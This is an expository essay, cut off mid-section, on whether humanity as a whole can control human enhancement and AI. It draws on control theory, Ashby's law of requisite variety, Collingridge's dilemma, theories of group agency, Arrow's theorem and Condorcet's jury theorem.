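# Whether humanity as a whole can keep control of human enhancement and AI technologies

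## The question, the technologies and what being in control means

Transhumanism is the belief that people should use science and technology to raise human abilities and lifespan far beyond their present range, and so direct their own evolution. The practice is more neutrally called human enhancement. Artificial intelligence (AI) has a separate history but raises the same political problem. Both could change what human beings are able to do, and who or what makes decisions on their behalf, for everyone and perhaps permanently. The question is whether humanity as a whole can keep control of them. That would mean some eight billion people, acting through existing governments, treaties, companies and other institutions, deciding how these technologies develop and ensuring that the decision is followed.

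### An idea about the whole species

The biologist Julian Huxley, the first director-general of UNESCO, popularized the word "transhumanism". In his 1957 essay *Transhumanism*, reprinted in a journal in 2015, he compared humanity to someone who finds himself "managing director" of evolution without having applied for the job. He argued that humanity cannot turn the job down, because it already determines the future direction of evolution on Earth, whether or not it is conscious of doing so. He hoped that the species would transcend itself "in its entirety, as humanity", and not only through a few individuals. The question of what humanity can do as a whole has therefore been part of transhumanism since the idea got its name. Huxley said little about how humanity should go about this. He called for research into human possibilities, better education and a concerted population policy. The closest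 he came to describing a mechanism was his claim that once enough people sincerely believe in transhumanism, the species will be on the threshold of a new kind of existence.

Governments had by then already tried to steer human heredity, and the results explain much of the later movement's character. As Bostrom recounts in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), the United States, Sweden, Switzerland and several other countries ran eugenics programmes in the twentieth century. American authorities forcibly sterilised some 64,000 people between 1907 and 1963, and the Nazi programme ended in the murder of millions. After that, few people wanted to build a better humanity from a central plan. Optimists about the future grew wary of collectively organised social change and placed their hopes in space travel, medicine and computers instead, and transhumanists came to stress individual liberty.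 The movement kept Huxley's ambition for the species but gave up central planning, which leaves it unclear who, if anyone, controls how the species changes.

Four enhancement technologies matter most here. In embryo selection, a clinic tests several embryos from in vitro fertilisation and the parents choose one partly on its genes, without any change to its DNA. Gene editing changes DNA, and an edit to an embryo, egg or sperm is heritable, meaning that the person's descendants receive it too. The biochemist J. B. S. Haldane predicted as early as 1923 that genetics would make people taller, healthier and smarter. Brain implants read signals from the brain or send signals into it. Neuralink expects its first users to be people with disabilities, though some people believe that such devices could later enhance anyone, according to The Conversation's *Transhumanism*. Life extension is the oldest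 goal of the four. In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet speculated that medicine might lengthen life with no specific limit.

AI covers systems that infer, from the input they receive, how to generate outputs such as text, predictions or decisions. The case for considering it alongside human enhancement goes back at least to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine able to surpass people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, and would soon leave human intelligence far behind. A more practical reason comes from *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022), which argues that AI could speed up science, including biotechnology, and that faster science would make it harder for governance to keep pace with any new technology. Very different parties make the decisions about these technologies,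 such as a couple at a clinic, a surgeon and a patient, or a company training a model.

### What it takes to be in control

People who write about AI often use the phrase "loss of control" but seldom explain what control is. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where a goal is a state of the world, or a set of such states, that somebody wants. By this definition, nobody is in control of winning the lottery, short of cheating, because no action makes a win reliable. Humanity isn't in control of the sunrise either, because control requires action that makes a difference, and the sun will rise whatever anyone does.

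This definition of being in control distinguishes the entity that sets a goal from the system it uses to pursue that goal, but allows the two to overlap. In the Apollo programme, the United States set the goal of landing a person on the Moon and used up to 400,000 of its own workers to achieve it. The entity does not need a leader either. Mathematicians as a community set and reach goals without a central office to approve them. This breadth matters because a definition restricted to entities with a single commander would settle the question about humanity before anyone had looked at the evidence.

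Being in control then has four requirements. As an illustration, suppose the world wanted to allow heritable gene editing only to prevent serious inherited disease.

The world would first have to be able to set and reset that goal. Goals form a hierarchy, with broad ideals at the top, strategic and tactical goals beneath them, and day-to-day operational goals at the bottom. A deadlocked parliament fails to set a goal. A tourist who refuses to leave a blocked road fails to reset one, and by sticking to his route, a low-level goal, he misses his flight and loses the holiday, a higher one. In the gene-editing case, the world would need a way to tighten the rule if edits proved more dangerous than expected, and to loosen it if they proved much safer.

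It would also need a working control loop, a repeated cycle of sensing a situation, deciding what to do and intervening. For example, people have to find out what clinics are doing, judge it and be able to stop it. Each stage can fail while the others work. As an example of failed sensing, Chin and colleagues describe a bus company that plans its routes using data from its timetable app and so overlooks elderly passengers, who use the app less. Decisions go wrong when the people making them have a poor understanding of what they are trying to control. An intervention can be correct but too late, like the right antibiotic given after an infection has spread.

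Requisite variety, the third requirement, means having enough different responses to match the disturbances that arise. The paper distinguishes between what a system could do and what it will do. A heater may be powerful enough to warm a room through a blizzard, but the room will still go cold if the heater's settings never let it run at full power. A treaty with severe penalties that no government is willing to apply has the same defect.

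The last requirement is alignment among subsystems. A large entity works through smaller ones that have their own goals, and those goals must be compatible where they affect the larger entity's work. A delivery company needs its drivers to want parcels to arrive on time, but their hobbies don't matter. For the gene-editing rule, the relevant subsystems would be national regulators, clinics and laboratories. A country that hoped to earn money from foreign patients seeking banned edits would be badly misaligned.

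These last two requirements are in tension. Rules that keep subordinates in line usually narrow what they can do, leaving fewer ways to respond when something unexpected happens. For example, if a delivery company dictated every turn, its drivers couldn't change route when a road was blocked, and parcels would arrive late.

### Ashby's law in numbers

The mathematics at the core of the third requirement comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) presents it as a game in which two players choose from a table. The first player, the source of disturbances, picks a row. The second, the regulator, sees the choice and picks a column. The cell where they cross gives the outcome, and the regulator tries to get the same good outcome every time. To keep the game from being too easy, Ashby required that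 no outcome appear twice in the same column, so a single response never turns two different disturbances into the same result.

Suppose a regulator has three responses to twelve disturbances. It uses a different response for each of the first three disturbances, and in the best case all three give outcome A. For the fourth, it must reuse a response. By the condition, that response cannot give A again, so a second outcome has to appear. Each outcome can result from at most three disturbances, so the twelve disturbances lead to at least 12 ÷ 3 = 4 different outcomes. If only A is acceptable, the regulator fails against at least nine of the twelve. It would need twelve responses to get A every time.

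In general, with *r* disturbances and *c* responses, the number of outcomes cannot fall below *r*/*c*. Ashby preferred to measure variety in logarithms, which turns the division into a subtraction. The variety of outcomes is then at least the variety of disturbances minus the variety of responses. In the example, using base-two logarithms, that minimum is 3.58 − 1.58 = 2 bits, or four outcomes.

Some disturbances need no response because something passive absorbs them, as a tortoise's shell absorbs bites and blows. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a Principia Cybernetica page, therefore subtracts a further term for buffering. If each response could give the same outcome against two disturbances, the minimum in the example would drop from four to two. Similarly, a society that can absorb mistakes needs fewer responses to them.

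The law concerns possible arrangements of a table and does not depend on experiment, so no invention can overturn it. An invention can only add responses or disturbances. Ashby concluded that Hitler, whose control over Germany was commonly described as total, amounted as a regulator to "1 man-power, and no more". He admitted that the chief virtue of this claim was its exactness and that its truth remained to be tested. It seems too strong, because a ruler with competent and obedient officials can use their responses as well as his own. He then depends on their staying obedient, which is the alignment requirement again. Handing decisions to a few people does not by itself supply the variety that a hard problem requires. Eight billion people have an enormous stock of possible responses, but there is no assurance that they will use them towards the same end.

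Ashby's law has two limitations when applied to world politics. Nobody has counted the disturbances that AI or human enhancement will produce, so at this scale the law supports only a qualitative warning. Ashby also assumed that outside considerations had already fixed the regulator's goal. That assumption is harmless for a thermostat, but agreeing on the goal may be the hardest part for humanity.

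### Influence, survival and control by someone else

Influence is one of the things easily mistaken for control. Every couple who choose an embryo and every person who relies on an AI system for advice influence the future a little, and their combined influence may be very large. It amounts to control only if it follows from a goal that the group set and could have revised. Huxley's managing director shapes evolution whether or not he knows it, but he does not control it until he decides on an outcome and brings it about.

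Survival is also distinct from control. Chin and colleagues point out that losing control rarely destroys whoever loses it, as when people miss trains or governments lose elections, and that a patient in a coma sets no goals but is still alive. Humanity could likewise go on living, even comfortably, on a course that it never chose and cannot change. *Brave New World*, the 1932 novel by Huxley's brother Aldous, depicts something close to this. Ten world controllers run a static caste society in which everybody is looked after, drugs and conditioning keep the population placid, and hardly anybody has a say.

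The novel also illustrates control by someone other than humanity as a whole. Control is always relative to who has it and at what level. Chin and colleagues treat the AI company Google DeepMind as being in control with respect to its aim of building artificial general intelligence, since it has a plausible goal and is making progress towards it. That progress is not evidence that humanity chose the goal. Similarly, if a state imposed worldwide rules on gene editing by force, the technology would be under that state's control rather than humanity's, even if the rules were good. Likewise, officials rather than humanity as a whole controlled the American sterilisation programmes.

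For the same reason, people can control AI systems without controlling how AI changes the world. Engineers might get every model to do exactly what its owner wants while competition among the owners leads to an outcome that none of them would have chosen. People can also lose control without any machine gaining it, if AI merely disrupts the institutions through which they used to get things done. When this happens slowly, it is called gradual disempowerment.

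Being in control does not require total control, which no entity has ever had. A shepherd with a good dog controls the flock without controlling each sheep. Similarly, humanity could control the general direction of a technology while leaving millions of particular decisions alone. It could also have control over one narrow goal but not over a closely related one.

### Why timing is hard: Collingridge's dilemma

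Even an entity that meets the four requirements may meet them at the wrong time. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). His best-known formulation, reproduced in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012), is that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and that by the time the need is obvious, change has become expensive, difficult and slow. In terms of the control loop, sensing fails early on, and by the time it works, intervention fails.

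The law scholar Edward Parson explains each half in *Social Control of Technological Risks*. Early on, a technology is still changing, and its effects depend on how people will use it and adapt their lives to it, which nobody can observe yet. Later, companies, workers and customers have a stake in its continuing and resist change. Parson adds a second mechanism from the management of fisheries and other natural resources. When the safe level of exploitation is uncertain, political pressure pushes officials towards optimistic estimates, so a society may exceed that level even while trying to be careful. Clarke and Whittlestone see a related "pacing problem" in AI. Developers know more about their systems than regulators do, technology companies can outbid governments for talented staff, and interest groups lobby to keep the arrangements that suit them.

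Parson thinks experience has refuted the extreme form of the dilemma, in which adequate control is impossible. Industrial democracies have controlled many technological risks rather well, and he sorts the successes into three kinds. In some cases the technology was new but the way it did harm was familiar, as with pollutants from combustion. In others, a small number of expert operators could build in layers of precaution. A third group of risks arose in scientific research, which funders can pause. Control often lagged, as when millions of dirty cars were on the road before anyone started cleaning them up, but then it caught up.

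He is much less optimistic about risks that arise from how people respond to a technology. His example is the genetic enhancement of children, where parents might feel compelled to match what other parents are buying. He is also much less optimistic about technologies, including AI, that are so loosely defined that any rule will cover too much or too little. Both subjects of this report are therefore among the cases where he expects the most trouble.

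The good news has two further limits. Parson's successes come mainly from the United States and other industrial democracies, so they show what states can do. The clearest case of success by humanity as a whole is the agreement to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Catching up late also works only if repairing the damage can wait, and Parson concedes that nature has to be forgiving. A city can clean its air after thirty years of pollution, but a genetic change is much harder to undo once it has passed to someone's grandchildren.

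Collingridge proposed remedies for his dilemma, though Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), complain that people cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the remedies. He wanted societies to favour corrigible technologies, whose errors people can detect and correct at tolerable cost. He also recommended keeping several technical options open, managing entrenchment before it sets in, and preferring many small units to a few huge ones. This advice is sensible, and it shifts the problem from predicting the future to choosing technologies that can be corrected when predictions are wrong. But a country or company that passes up a profitable technology because it would be hard to reverse gains little if its rivals go ahead, and it is not obvious who would take the advice on behalf of humanity as a whole.

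### The pessimistic argument

An opinion article in Independent Australia puts the resulting worry in popular form. It grants that people have so far stayed in control of their technology, but suggests that global society lacks the "cognitive quality" to manage what is coming over the long term. It says that any improvement would have to be collaborative, and that it may take a crisis to build a consensus, by which time it could be too late. The steps below reconstruct the argument in wording that does not come from any one author.

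1. To control human enhancement and AI, humanity must set a shared goal, notice departures from it and act in time.
2. Humanity has no body that sets such goals, it judges poorly at that scale, and competition drives it.
3. Remedies for these defects will come too late or will themselves need controlling.
4. So something other than collective choice will decide where these technologies go.

Premise 1 nearly follows from the definition of control, with a point about timing added from Collingridge. The word "shared" is doubtful. If a shared goal is one that all eight billion people endorse, no country meets that standard for its own population either, and the argument would show that no country can keep control. A weaker reading requires only a goal that most people or their governments accept and that binds the rest well enough. Chin and colleagues seem to accept something like this weaker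 reading. They count the United Nations' development goals and the Kyoto Protocol on climate change as examples of humanity setting goals, and suggest that the slowness of such processes may even be an advantage.

Premise 2 combines three claims that could be true or false independently. On the first, the same authors hold that humanity has no defined locus of authority, no explicit objectives and no designed control loop, which is somewhat at odds with their praise for the United Nations. The second, about judgement, is an empirical question on which intuition is a poor guide. In support of the third, Clarke and Whittlestone note that without a high degree of cooperation, each actor must devote part of its resources to military and economic competitiveness or lose out to others, which leaves less for building the world it would like to see.

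Much of the argument's force comes from premise 3. An obvious response to poor collective judgement is to improve it, but the most ambitious proposals for doing so involve enhanced minds, linked brains or advice from AI, which are the technologies humanity was supposed to get under control first. The problem is circular only if the remedy has to be as powerful and as poorly understood as the technology it is meant to govern. That may not be necessary, since a modest and well-understood tool could help people govern a more powerful one.

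The conclusion does not specify what the "something other" would be. It could be competition, accident, a dominant state or company, or AI systems themselves, and some of these might produce tolerable results. An entity can be in control of one goal and not another, so the conclusion can hold for only some goals. A single prohibition that the whole world kept would refute the argument in its absolute form, but it would do little to weaken the version that troubles most people, in which humanity manages to forbid one or two things and still has no say over the general direction.

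## Whether humanity can count as a decision-maker

Premise 2 of the pessimistic argument begins with the claim that humanity has no body that sets goals for it. As a claim about institutions, this is easy to check, since no world parliament exists. It is harder to determine whether eight billion people could decide anything as a group. When newspapers report that a company decided to close a factory, they mean more than that many people in it had similar thoughts. Whether humanity could ever decide something in the same sense depends on what makes a group an agent.

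### What turns a crowd into an agent

According to the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit's theory, as *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) summarises it, an agent needs beliefs or other states that represent the world, desires or other states that motivate it, and a capacity to process both and act on them. Anything that has all three is an agent. These conditions don't require a brain or consciousness, so companies, churches and governments can meet them.

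Acting together is not enough to make people a group agent, which can pursue its goals in varied circumstances. *Five elements of group agency* (Pettit, 2023) illustrates this with a rescue. Strangers on a beach see a child in danger in the water, realise that nobody can reach the child alone, and form a human chain. They have acted jointly, but if the child had been on a crumbling cliff instead, we could not tell from how they are organised what the group would have done, because they have no standing way of making plans.

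Pettit adds four elements. Members must knowingly go along with the roles the group requires of them. They need not do so by free choice, since a worker whose alternative is starvation still counts. They must also authorise a voice that settles what the group believes and wants. Unless one person supplies that voice, the members have to construct it through some procedure. With a voice, the group can make commitments and be held responsible for breaking them.

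Margaret Gilbert bases her theory on what people openly undertake together. When two people say "we believe that it is going to rain", Gilbert argues, they may mean more than that each of them believes it. They may have a joint commitment, which makes them what she calls a plural subject. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Joint Commitment*, people become jointly committed to a goal "as a body" when each expresses readiness to be so committed and all of them know it. Her favourite examples involve two people walking or painting a room together, but she also applies the idea to whole countries. She argues, according to the same journal's review of *A Theory of Political Obligation*, that a political society exists because its members have jointly committed to upholding its institutions.

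Humanity does badly on both theories. Most obviously, it lacks the voice that Pettit's theory requires. A company board can make something company policy by passing a resolution, but the UN secretary-general can announce a hope for humanity without making it anyone's policy. The World Health Organization ran the campaign that eradicated smallpox, so it is a better candidate for the agent than humanity as a whole. Gilbert's theory requires people to express readiness to pursue a common goal, and most people have never done so for gene editing or AI. Treaties come closer, but governments make the commitments, so any plural subject that results is made up of states.

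Wringe's *Global Obligations, Collective Capacities, and 'Ought Implies Can'* concludes that no theory of collective agency makes humanity an uncontroversial example of an agent. The more demanding theories require a formal decision structure, which a world state or federation might provide. The less demanding ones mostly aim to explain small groups whose members can talk face to face.

People can do things together without forming an agent, so whether humanity is one matters less than it seems to. Wringe imagines a boat that is taking on water close to land. The crew can bring it in safely if everyone who can swim jumps out, but there is no time to hold a meeting. The swimmers can save the boat only by acting together, and they could hardly excuse a failure to do so by saying that they had never set up a decision procedure. Collins, in *Abilities and Obligations*, agrees that unorganised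 groups have abilities. A mob can storm a parliament building, and humanity can make the Earth uninhabitable. But she holds that a group is an agent, and can make decisions, only if there is a commitment to making its beliefs and preferences fit together. She concludes that humanity probably can alleviate global warming but has no obligation to do so.

Wringe defends the possibility that humanity has duties, while *Joint Duties and Global Moral Obligations* rejects his argument and finds it implausible that all humans together have a duty to mitigate climate change. Wringe and Collins agree that a group can bring something about without being able to decide on it, which is the point that matters for control. Chin and colleagues' example of mathematicians, who reach goals without a central office, suggests that control may not require full group agency either. So even if humanity is not an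 agent, it does not follow directly that humanity cannot control its technology.

The boat is a favourable case, though, because everyone on board can see the water coming in and each swimmer knows what would help. With AI and human enhancement, people disagree about whether there is an emergency. Control also includes being able to revise a goal, and a crowd that does the right thing without deciding on it has no obvious way to change course later.

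### The discursive dilemma

Suppose the world adopted majority voting to make its decisions. Three blocs of equal size consider a new technology. All agree that the world should ban it if and only if it is dangerous and a ban is enforceable.

| | The technology is dangerous | A ban is enforceable | Ban it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bloc B | Yes | No | No |
| Bloc C | No | Yes | No |
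| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each bloc's views are consistent, but the majority positions contradict each other. The blocs hold by two to one that the technology is dangerous and that a ban is enforceable, yet by the same margin they reject the ban that these two claims support. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma, and it allows whoever chooses the question on the ballot to determine the result. If the votes on the two reasons settle the matter, the world bans the technology against the wishes of two blocs. If the blocs vote directly on the ban, they reject it, and the world cannot give a coherent reason for doing so.

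The blocs also have an incentive to vote dishonestly. If the votes on the reasons decide the outcome, bloc B can block a ban it considers unworkable by denying a danger it believes is real.

Pettit thinks groups can easily fix this problem with what he calls the straw-vote procedure. The members vote on each issue as it arises and check the result against their earlier votes. If it fits, they adopt it provisionally, and if not, they identify the votes that clash and discuss which to give up. Here the blocs could accept the ban, or decide on reflection that the technology is safe or that a ban would not work. In each case, the group holds at least one position that a majority of its members voted against. For Pettit, this is what it means for a group to have a mind of its own. Related results show that almost any method of settling each issue purely from the members' views on that issue has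 similar problems.

The dilemma leaves open the possibility that humanity could reach a coherent position, but somebody has to notice the contradiction and be able to send the question back. A parliament or a board can do this. In world politics, scientists might assess the danger, inspectors might assess enforceability and governments might decide on the ban, with nobody responsible for making their answers consistent. Pettit observes that if no member will change position, the group fails and may have to dissolve. Humanity can't dissolve, so it would carry on without a ban, since leaving a technology legal requires no vote.

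### Ban, license or free use

List (2012) points out that the discursive dilemma generalises an older puzzle about preferences, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose the three blocs now rank three policies.

- Bloc A prefers a ban to licensing, and licensing to free use.
- Bloc B prefers licensing to free use, and free use to a ban.
- Bloc C prefers free use to a ban, and a ban to licensing. It would rather nobody had the technology than see a few rich companies collect the licences.

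Suppose three blocs, A, B and C, have one vote each. A and C prefer a ban to licensing, A and B prefer licensing to free use, and B and C prefer free use to a ban. Every policy loses to another by two votes to one, so the outcome depends on the order of voting, even though the blocs' preferences stay the same. If the blocs first choose between a ban and licensing and then put the winner against free use, free use wins. If they start with licensing against free use, the ban wins. If they start with free use against a ban, licensing wins.

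The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether a better procedure could avoid such trouble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out his answer in its modern form. A finite number of people each rank a fixed set of alternatives from best to worst, with ties allowed, and a procedure derives a social comparison of the alternatives from those rankings. Arrow considered five conditions.

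- **Unrestricted domain:** the procedure works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- **Social ordering:** its output is always a complete and transitive ranking, perhaps with ties, and so never a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto:** if everybody strictly prefers *x* to *y*, then *x* ranks strictly above *y* socially.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no person whose strict preferences always become the social preferences, whatever the others want.
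- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the social ranking of *x* and *y* stays the same whenever every individual's ranking of those two stays the same, however the rankings of other alternatives change.

Arrow's theorem is that if there are more than two alternatives, no procedure satisfies all five conditions. Majority voting on pairs, for example, meets every condition except social ordering.

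Some theorists, following the political scientist William Riker, conclude that government by the will of the people is an incoherent illusion. The theorem applies equally to three friends choosing a restaurant and to eight billion people choosing a policy on embryos. A pessimist who uses it to argue that humanity cannot decide must also accept that no democracy can, including Denmark. That claim is stronger than premise 2 needs, and most people will not believe it.

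The theorem also does not show how often cycles happen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, if every combination of rankings is equally probable, cycles become more likely as the number of voters and options grows. Real opinions are not distributed like that, and even small systematic departures from equal probability can make cycles much rarer.

If bloc C changed its second choice from a ban to licensing, all three blocs would rank the policies along one scale from strict to permissive, and each would like a policy less the further it lay from the bloc's favourite. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that when an odd number of voters have preferences of this kind, called single-peaked, majority voting never produces a cycle and the middle voter's favourite wins. In this case the winner would be licensing, which would beat each of its rivals by two to one.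 Discussion may push people towards a shared scale, and experiments in which citizens deliberated before giving their opinions fit this idea, although the evidence is limited.

Other ways to avoid the problem use more information. Voters could grade the policies instead of ranking them, or they could use the Borda count, which gives points for each place in a ranking and violates the independence condition. With two points for a first place and one for a second, the three blocs' cycle becomes a three-way tie. This result is coherent, but it doesn't settle which policy to choose. The Borda count can also reward voters who misstate their preferences.

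Arrow's theorem does not apply when there are only two options, so a yes-or-no vote on one prohibition cannot produce cycles. But somebody must first reduce the options to two, and votes on connected yes-or-no questions can still produce the discursive dilemma.

The economist James Buchanan argued that orderly preferences belong to individuals and that there is no reason to demand them of a society. Arrow replied that orderly social preferences keep the outcome from depending on the path that leads to it. On the question of control, Arrow has the stronger argument. If the order of votes determines whether the world bans a technology or leaves it unrestricted, the person who sets the agenda has more control over the technology than the voters do.

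### Whether a civilization can act

These results concern procedures humanity might adopt. Sandberg (2025), in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, asks whether humanity already behaves something like an agent. His immediate interest is whether a civilization can have virtues such as patience and prudence, which it could hardly have if it never did anything. He thinks it can. Human civilization has become greener, for instance, because scientists noticed environmental risks, activists publicised them, and governments and international organisations deliberated and responded with laws and treaties. But he doubts that a market can be fully virtuous, since it may produce good results without anyone having reflected on how to achieve them.

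An old objection is that humanity's course follows fixed laws, whatever individuals intend. Winwood Reade wrote in 1872 that man is an enigma as a single atom but "as a whole he is a mathematical problem". Similarly, the molecules of a gas collide in complicated ways, but the details average out, and pressure and temperature follow simple laws. If the laws of economics and game theory fix humanity's behaviour in the same way, humanity makes no choices for which anyone could praise or blame it.

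Sandberg replies that in human affairs the details do not always average out. He borrows an argument from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that ideas shape history and that nobody can predict an idea before someone has it. Small events can also grow until they change the largest patterns, as when one slipping crystal grain starts an earthquake. The outcome of the 1944 Bretton Woods conference, which shaped the world's monetary system for decades, depended on particular people and their ideas, and on a fair amount of chance.

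This is a good reply to the claim that history is fixed, but it gives little reason to think humanity can be in control. An earthquake that starts with a single grain is unpredictable, but nobody controls it. If the future of AI depended on who happened to attend one meeting, it would not be fixed, but humanity would not have chosen it either. Sandberg recognizes part of this problem, since he also considers the opposite objection, that history is too haphazard for any collective action. He answers that people build institutions to reduce uncertainty, and that large ones, such as the Catholic Church in medieval Europe, can coordinate action across a civilization. This is better evidence for collective control than the earthquake, though the Church represented only part of the world and did not ask most of its members what they wanted.

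An autonomous agent controls its actions through reflection and its own choices, and Sandberg concedes that humanity's present capacity for this is "questionable". Humanity's institutions make reflection possible, but they have too little control over what humanity does, because states answer to no common authority. He still cites the Montreal Protocol on ozone and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as signs of what coordination can sometimes achieve. Humanity could become more autonomous without a singleton, a single decision-making agency at the highest level, since a person with conflicting impulses can still be autonomous. He suggests that AI might help humanity coordinate, a theme of his book with Holm and Fisher.

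This changes premise 2 from a flat denial into a claim about degree and timing. Sandberg accepts that humanity has little autonomy now, but he thinks it has far more than it did a few centuries ago and may be gaining more. The pessimist can accept all of that and still ask whether autonomy that grows over centuries will grow soon enough to control technologies that change within years.

In *Why it's time for a new ethical perspective on humanity*, the philosopher Toby Ord grants that humanity "is not a coherent agent", since people disagree deeply and compete constantly. But he thinks this is true of all collective agents, and people still talk about a company's interests or a country's priorities. He compares humanity to an adolescent because it is about 200,000 years old and a typical species lasts about a million years. Like a teenager, humanity is rapidly gaining strength and is careless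 about long-term consequences, but it has no guardian to keep it out of trouble.

We can reasonably assess humanity in this way whether or not it can make decisions, just as we can judge how well a road network serves a region without supposing that the network makes choices. The comparison with companies is weaker, because a company has a board whose decision settles disagreements among its staff for practical purposes, and humanity has no such body. Ord's definition of humanity also includes the hundred billion people who came before us and all future generations, none of whom can take part in a decision today. His view is therefore compatible with the first claim in premise 2. It provides a standard for judging what people do together without specifying who will act on the judgement.

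### Who "we" are

In Hyperdimensional's *On Technological Destiny*, Dean Ball argues that it is misleading to ask where "we" are heading with technology, or to complain that nobody asked us whether we wanted artificial general intelligence. Such talk would make sense if humanity were a single mind, but "history does not unfold by show of hands", he writes. He argues that English grammar encourages people to imagine that someone is steering, because every verb needs a subject. He adds that nobody could have foreseen where electricity would lead. It allowed people to paint their walls white, because they no longer had to hide the soot from kerosene lamps, and it made the assembly line possible, which changed the labour market for decades.

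Ball accepts the first claim in premise 2 more completely than anyone else here, but he doesn't see it as a defect. People have conflicting dreams for the future, so he wants the state to act as an umpire that enforces basic rules and keeps any one dream from dominating. He thinks world government is neither feasible nor desirable. He thinks individuals can still make a difference by building tools and persuading others, and that they are more powerful than the imaginary "we".

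Two steps in Ball's argument need more support. His example of electricity shows that people foresee the effects of technology poorly, but that would be equally true if a single mind governed the world. Countries are not single minds either, yet they pass and enforce laws. Ball's umpire needs somebody to write the rules, and within a country citizens and their representatives do so. He shows only that no such arrangement covers the whole world. His preference for competing visions also suits some technologies better than others. People can live with different wall colours, but one country's decision about heritable edits or powerful AI may affect everyone.

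The essay *On the emergence of history's reins* treats humanity's ability to steer its future as a matter of degree. It identifies three obstacles to choosing a long-run path: people understand the distant effects of their actions poorly, care more about nearer things, and struggle to coordinate. These obstacles are not absolute. The campaign to abolish slavery and the founding of the United Nations were deliberate attempts to shape the world, and both partly succeeded, though they also had important consequences that nobody expected. Better steering would not require a single decision-maker, because many people with different aims could manage it if they saw disruptive forces coming and could agree to head them off. If this is right, the lack of a single decision-maker makes control harder but not impossible.

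In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) raise a different worry about the word. Ord has written that if we steer humanity to safety, we will have time to think, and Cremer and Kemp ask who "we" are. They criticize an approach to studying human extinction that combines transhumanism with the moral views that total well-being should be as large as possible and that effects on the far future should often outweigh those on the present. The approach's original definition of an existential catastrophe would include a future in which people lived sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress, which many people would be surprised to hear called a failure of humanity.

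Cremer and Kemp argue that talk about humanity's "potential" can hide value judgements, because the word sounds neutral but its meaning depends on someone's values. Ord proposes that humanity first make itself safe and only then reflect at length on what it wants. Cremer and Kemp object that safety measures already involve choices between values, such as how much surveillance to accept or whether to slow a technology down. They also doubt that the people making these judgements are typical. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 per cent of the 760 respondents were men, and the median age was in the early thirties. The survey is old and covers only one organisation. Cremer and Kemp also acknowledge that an unrepresentative view may still be correct.

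In Pettit's terms, Cremer and Kemp object to a voice that the members never authorised. The objection applies to Huxley's hope that the species would transcend itself as a whole, since he did not say how the rest of the species would be consulted. It also exposes a gap in premise 2, which treats the lack of a goal-setting body as the problem. A small group could create such a body and run it efficiently in humanity's name, but most people would have no more control than before. Cremer and Kemp want surveys and public deliberation to find out what people want from the far future. They say nobody yet knows how much of the wider population would accept even some of transhumanism's premises.

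## How well very large groups judge

Surveys and public deliberation, which Cremer and Kemp recommend, could show what people want from the future. But people who want sensible things can still be wrong about how to get them, and premise 2 also includes the claim that a group as large as humanity judges poorly. Judging here means answering questions that have a correct answer, such as whether a gene edit causes cancer or how soon AI will be able to do most office work. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to such questions because it is about combining preferences. The best-known mathematical result that does apply is much more encouraging.

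### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 Condorcet considered a group that answers a yes-or-no question by majority vote. He assumed that every member has the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that one member being right makes it no more or less likely that another is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that, under these assumptions, larger groups with an odd number of members are more likely to be right than smaller ones, and that the probability approaches certainty as the group grows.

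Take three people who are each right 60 per cent of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right about 65 per cent of the time. For a group of any odd size *n*, the calculation adds up the chances of every result in which more than half are right:

P(majority right) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*

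Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of *n*. If each person is right 60 per cent of the time (*p* = 0.6), the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75 per cent of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98 per cent. The votes behave like tosses of a biased coin, so as the group grows, the share of correct votes settles near 60 per cent, which is more than the half needed for a majority. Even if each person is right just 51 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of about 10,000 is right about 98 per cent of the time.

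By the same arithmetic, larger groups do worse when each member is more likely to be wrong than right. If each person is right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority vote among 11 people is right about 25 per cent of the time, and among 101 people about 2 per cent.

The assumption that everyone is equally competent matters too. Suppose an expert who is right 90 per cent of the time votes with two colleagues who are each right 60 per cent of the time. The majority is right only 79 per cent of the time, so the expert would do better alone. Similarly, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots roughly matched professional human forecasters, while a team of all 274 bots did much worse.

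The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people judge better than others, but he argues against leaving hard questions to a few experts. He says that nobody can identify the better judges beyond reasonable doubt, and that everyone else could rightly object to being ruled by them. For AI, the difficulty of identifying them may be as serious as the moral objection, because even the people with the best credentials have poor records on some important questions.

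### When everyone shares the same mistake

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail in a large population. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but it doesn't make their errors independent. They may all have read the same misleading report, or share a language, method or hypothesis that leads them to the wrong answer.

Suppose the available evidence is sound on 80 per cent of questions and misleading on the other 20 per cent. Each person is right two times in three when the evidence is sound, but only one time in three when it is misleading. Each person is still right 60 per cent of the time on average, but the group does far worse than before.

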